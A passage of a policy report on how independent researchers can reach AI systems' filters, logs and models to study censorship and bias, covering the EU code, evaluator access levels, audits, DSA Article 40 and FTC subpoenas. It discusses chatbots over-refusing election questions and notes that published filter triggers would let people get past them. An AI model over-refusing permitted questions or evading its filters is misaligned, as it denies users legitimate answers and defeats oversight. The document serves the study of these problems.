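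The broadest commitment so far is probably in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025. Signers of its safety chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI, while Meta refused to sign the code. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, the evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and must follow the company's disclosure policy.

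However, this promise concerns evaluators of "systemic risk". Every signatory has to assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A researcher who studies gender bias, for example by counting how many of the librarians a model draws are men, can't safely assume that the promise applies to them.

Other commitments are narrower or optional. OpenAI and Anthropic have policies that protect good-faith security research, which mainly means looking for ways to break into their systems. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that other companies can choose to adopt.

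### Access for safety evaluators

Some outsiders already get more than ordinary access. Several companies let chosen evaluators test a model before its release, for example to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that even these evaluators get too little information and time. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

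The EU code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

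An invited evaluator can get much better black-box access than a customer. The company may turn off its classifiers or provide a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse. This would be close to ideal for studying censorship. Suppose the finished product refuses 50% of questions about an election, the product without classifiers refuses 20%, and the helpful-only version refuses 1%. The classifiers would then account for 30 percentage points and the model's learned refusals for about 19. Outsiders have had to infer that split from error codes and stock phrases.

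*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for audits of whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. Auditors would see confidential material, check the company's claims against it and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do.

The proposal grades audits by how much auditors must take on trust. At AAL-1, the lowest of its four levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it for all leading developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

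They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse when those conditions change. This would help with audits of filters, because a company can change a filter overnight.

Neither proposal would necessarily help researchers who study bias or censorship. Charnock and colleagues deal only with dangerous capabilities. Brundage and colleagues cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. A biased hiring model might count as unintended behaviour, but a company could say an overcautious political filter is working as intended.

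Timing is another obstacle. Safety evaluators mostly work before release, when the finished app may not exist, but filters and rewriting instructions can change at any time afterwards. A company also has more reason to invite someone who might help it avoid a disaster by finding a weapons risk than someone who wants to measure how its model portrays Egyptians, since it may expect only bad publicity from that research.

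### European law in December 2026

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal right to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations, so researchers can't use this right to get data from ChatGPT yet.

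Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of services subject to those rules, so Claude and the Gemini app were not on it at that point. Some AI features were already covered because they belong to a listed service. Stanusch and colleagues treat Copilot in Bing as covered for this reason, and AlgorithmWatch has requested data on the AI Overviews in Google Search.

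Article 40 of the act offers researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers publicly accessible data, which researchers request directly from the company. They must be independent of commercial interests but don't have to belong to a university. The meaning of "publicly accessible" is unclear for a chatbot, whose conversations are mostly private. If the term covered ChatGPT's answers to a researcher's own automated prompts, Article 40(12) might override the ban on automated collection in OpenAI's terms. But platforms already dispute what counts as public.

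Article 40(4) covers internal data, which could include logs and filter records. Researchers have to apply to a national regulator to be vetted. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains the procedure in Ireland, where most of the large platforms have their European base. Applicants must be affiliated with a research organisation, have no commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and commit to publishing their results free of charge. They also have to show that they need the data and that the study concerns systemic risks in the EU. These risks include threats to elections and fundamental rights, so both political refusals and racial bias could qualify.

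The route has been slow so far. By May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests and none had obtained data, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Regulators had still not approved any requests by mid-September, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller cited in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

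Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe one rejection. Their team, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and learned on 19 February 2026 that the application had failed five of the seven criteria. The team could not prove that its members were university researchers because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. They had applied to the Dutch regulator, which could give only a non-binding opinion.

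The applicants accepted much of the blame, and later applicants have more guidance. But they also concluded that applying is a legal procedure that requires a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. OpenAI's European company is also Irish, so requests about ChatGPT will probably go to the same regulator. If a request filed in early January 2027 took the same 80 working days, the decision would come around the end of April, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

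The scope of the ChatGPT listing is also in doubt. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its audience, and that a chat doesn't necessarily involve a web search. They argue that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a "related system". Image generation is even further from search, so a researcher studying portraits would need a broad reading of the law.

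OpenAI could also dispute what counts as "data". Neither the act nor its detailed rules define the word, and Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by limiting the term to anonymised totals and ready-made datasets. On that reading, a researcher could get a count of blocked prompts but not the instructions for rewriting prompts. The act's definition of content moderation leaves similar room for dispute because, as Stanusch and colleagues note, it concerns material that users provide, so it fits a deleted post better than a chatbot's refusal to answer.

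The EU's AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right to data, but it requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. These summaries can help researchers decide which biases to look for, but not measure how strong they are. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model through its API or source code, and appoint independent experts to do the testing. An academic could get deep access this way, but only if the Commission appointed them and wanted their research question answered. Stanusch and colleagues add that the act does not address content moderation or freedom of expression.

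### The power to demand documents in the United States

US researchers have no general right to this kind of data, but regulators can demand it. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* also covered the inquiry.

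With such demands, the FTC can obtain filter rules and internal test results that no outside test could reveal. But the FTC chooses the questions and generally has to keep what it collects in an investigation confidential. Researchers may learn something if the case ends in a public complaint or settlement.

The agency can also order companies to answer questions for a general study, as it did with seven providers of companion chatbots in September 2025. These studies can lead to public reports, although its study of social media, which began in December 2020, took nearly four years to produce one.

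### The companies' objections and the proposed safeguards

A filter works partly because people don't know exactly what triggers it. If a company published the terms and thresholds it uses to block sexual images of real people, anyone determined to make such images would know what to avoid. One person could share a working prompt with thousands of others before the company fixed the filter. This would harm the people depicted, while most users would gain only a better explanation of why their requests were refused.

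Companies could instead publish each filter's subject, error rates and dates of change, and show the exact triggers only to vetted researchers. This would reveal otherwise unannounced changes, but the public still couldn't check why Copilot blocked far more election questions in English than in Greek. Secrecy also hampers honest researchers more than attackers, who can find the triggers by trial and error without worrying about the terms of service. The companies' argument for secrecy is strong for filters on biological weapons but much weaker for filters on questions about how to vote.

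Privacy is an equally serious objection to sharing logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and removing their names may not conceal who they are. In 2006, AOL released about 20 million search queries with numbers in place of users' names, and New York Times reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. A chat log usually contains far more detail than a list of searches.

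The safest alternative is for the company to run the researcher's analysis on its own computers and release only totals, leaving out any group so small that its totals could identify someone. But this could hide users of less common languages, for whom filters may work worst. The company also controls the categories, and the researcher can't read the blocked prompts to check the labels. Platforms weakened their case during the debate over Article 40. According to Bruns's notes on Weller's talk, they said their data was too sensitive to trust to researchers, while regularly selling the same data.

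Trade secrets are a good reason to protect weights in particular. A company can't recall a stolen copy, and the thief could run it without any filters. Even partial access can leak information. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it assigns to words, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another.

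Proposed safeguards include interfaces that don't expose the model's weights, temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and reading rooms on the company's premises. Other industries routinely use similar measures. But a company that designs the interface also decides which experiments auditors can run, and a confidentiality agreement can stop an auditor from publishing the most important finding. The safeguards also take up staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

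The secrecy argument is weaker for instructions than for weights, since Anthropic and xAI already publish system prompts. Under the DSA, a platform can still ask the regulator to amend a data request that would endanger trade secrets or security, but it has to propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

Companies also have reason to worry about the auditors. Some make mistakes. *Dual Standards*, for example, concluded that chatbot apps are consistently stricter than APIs, but its data don't support this, and a headline based on such a result can spread before anyone checks the statistics. Others may be dishonest. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, used a personality quiz to collect data from millions of Facebook profiles and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. A safe harbour might also attract people who want forbidden outputs and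 falsely claim to be doing research.

Vetting would keep some of these people out, though Goanta and Iamnitchi's experience suggests that it can also exclude qualified researchers. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual mistakes before publication but not influence the conclusions. This review is reasonable but needs a deadline, because a company could otherwise delay an embarrassing report until the model was out of date. Publishing the prompts and outputs also lets others find mistakes.

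An auditor who relies on a company's invitation for access, and perhaps on the company for payment, may hesitate to publish findings that would stop the company from inviting them back. Brundage and colleagues say that developers can already substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information.

They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but policymakers would have to create it first. If companies still chose and paid their auditors, some of the pressure to be lenient would remain.

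Revised prompts and labelled refusals largely avoid this problem if every customer gets them, because the company then can't choose who sees them. However, they reveal much less than the weights would.
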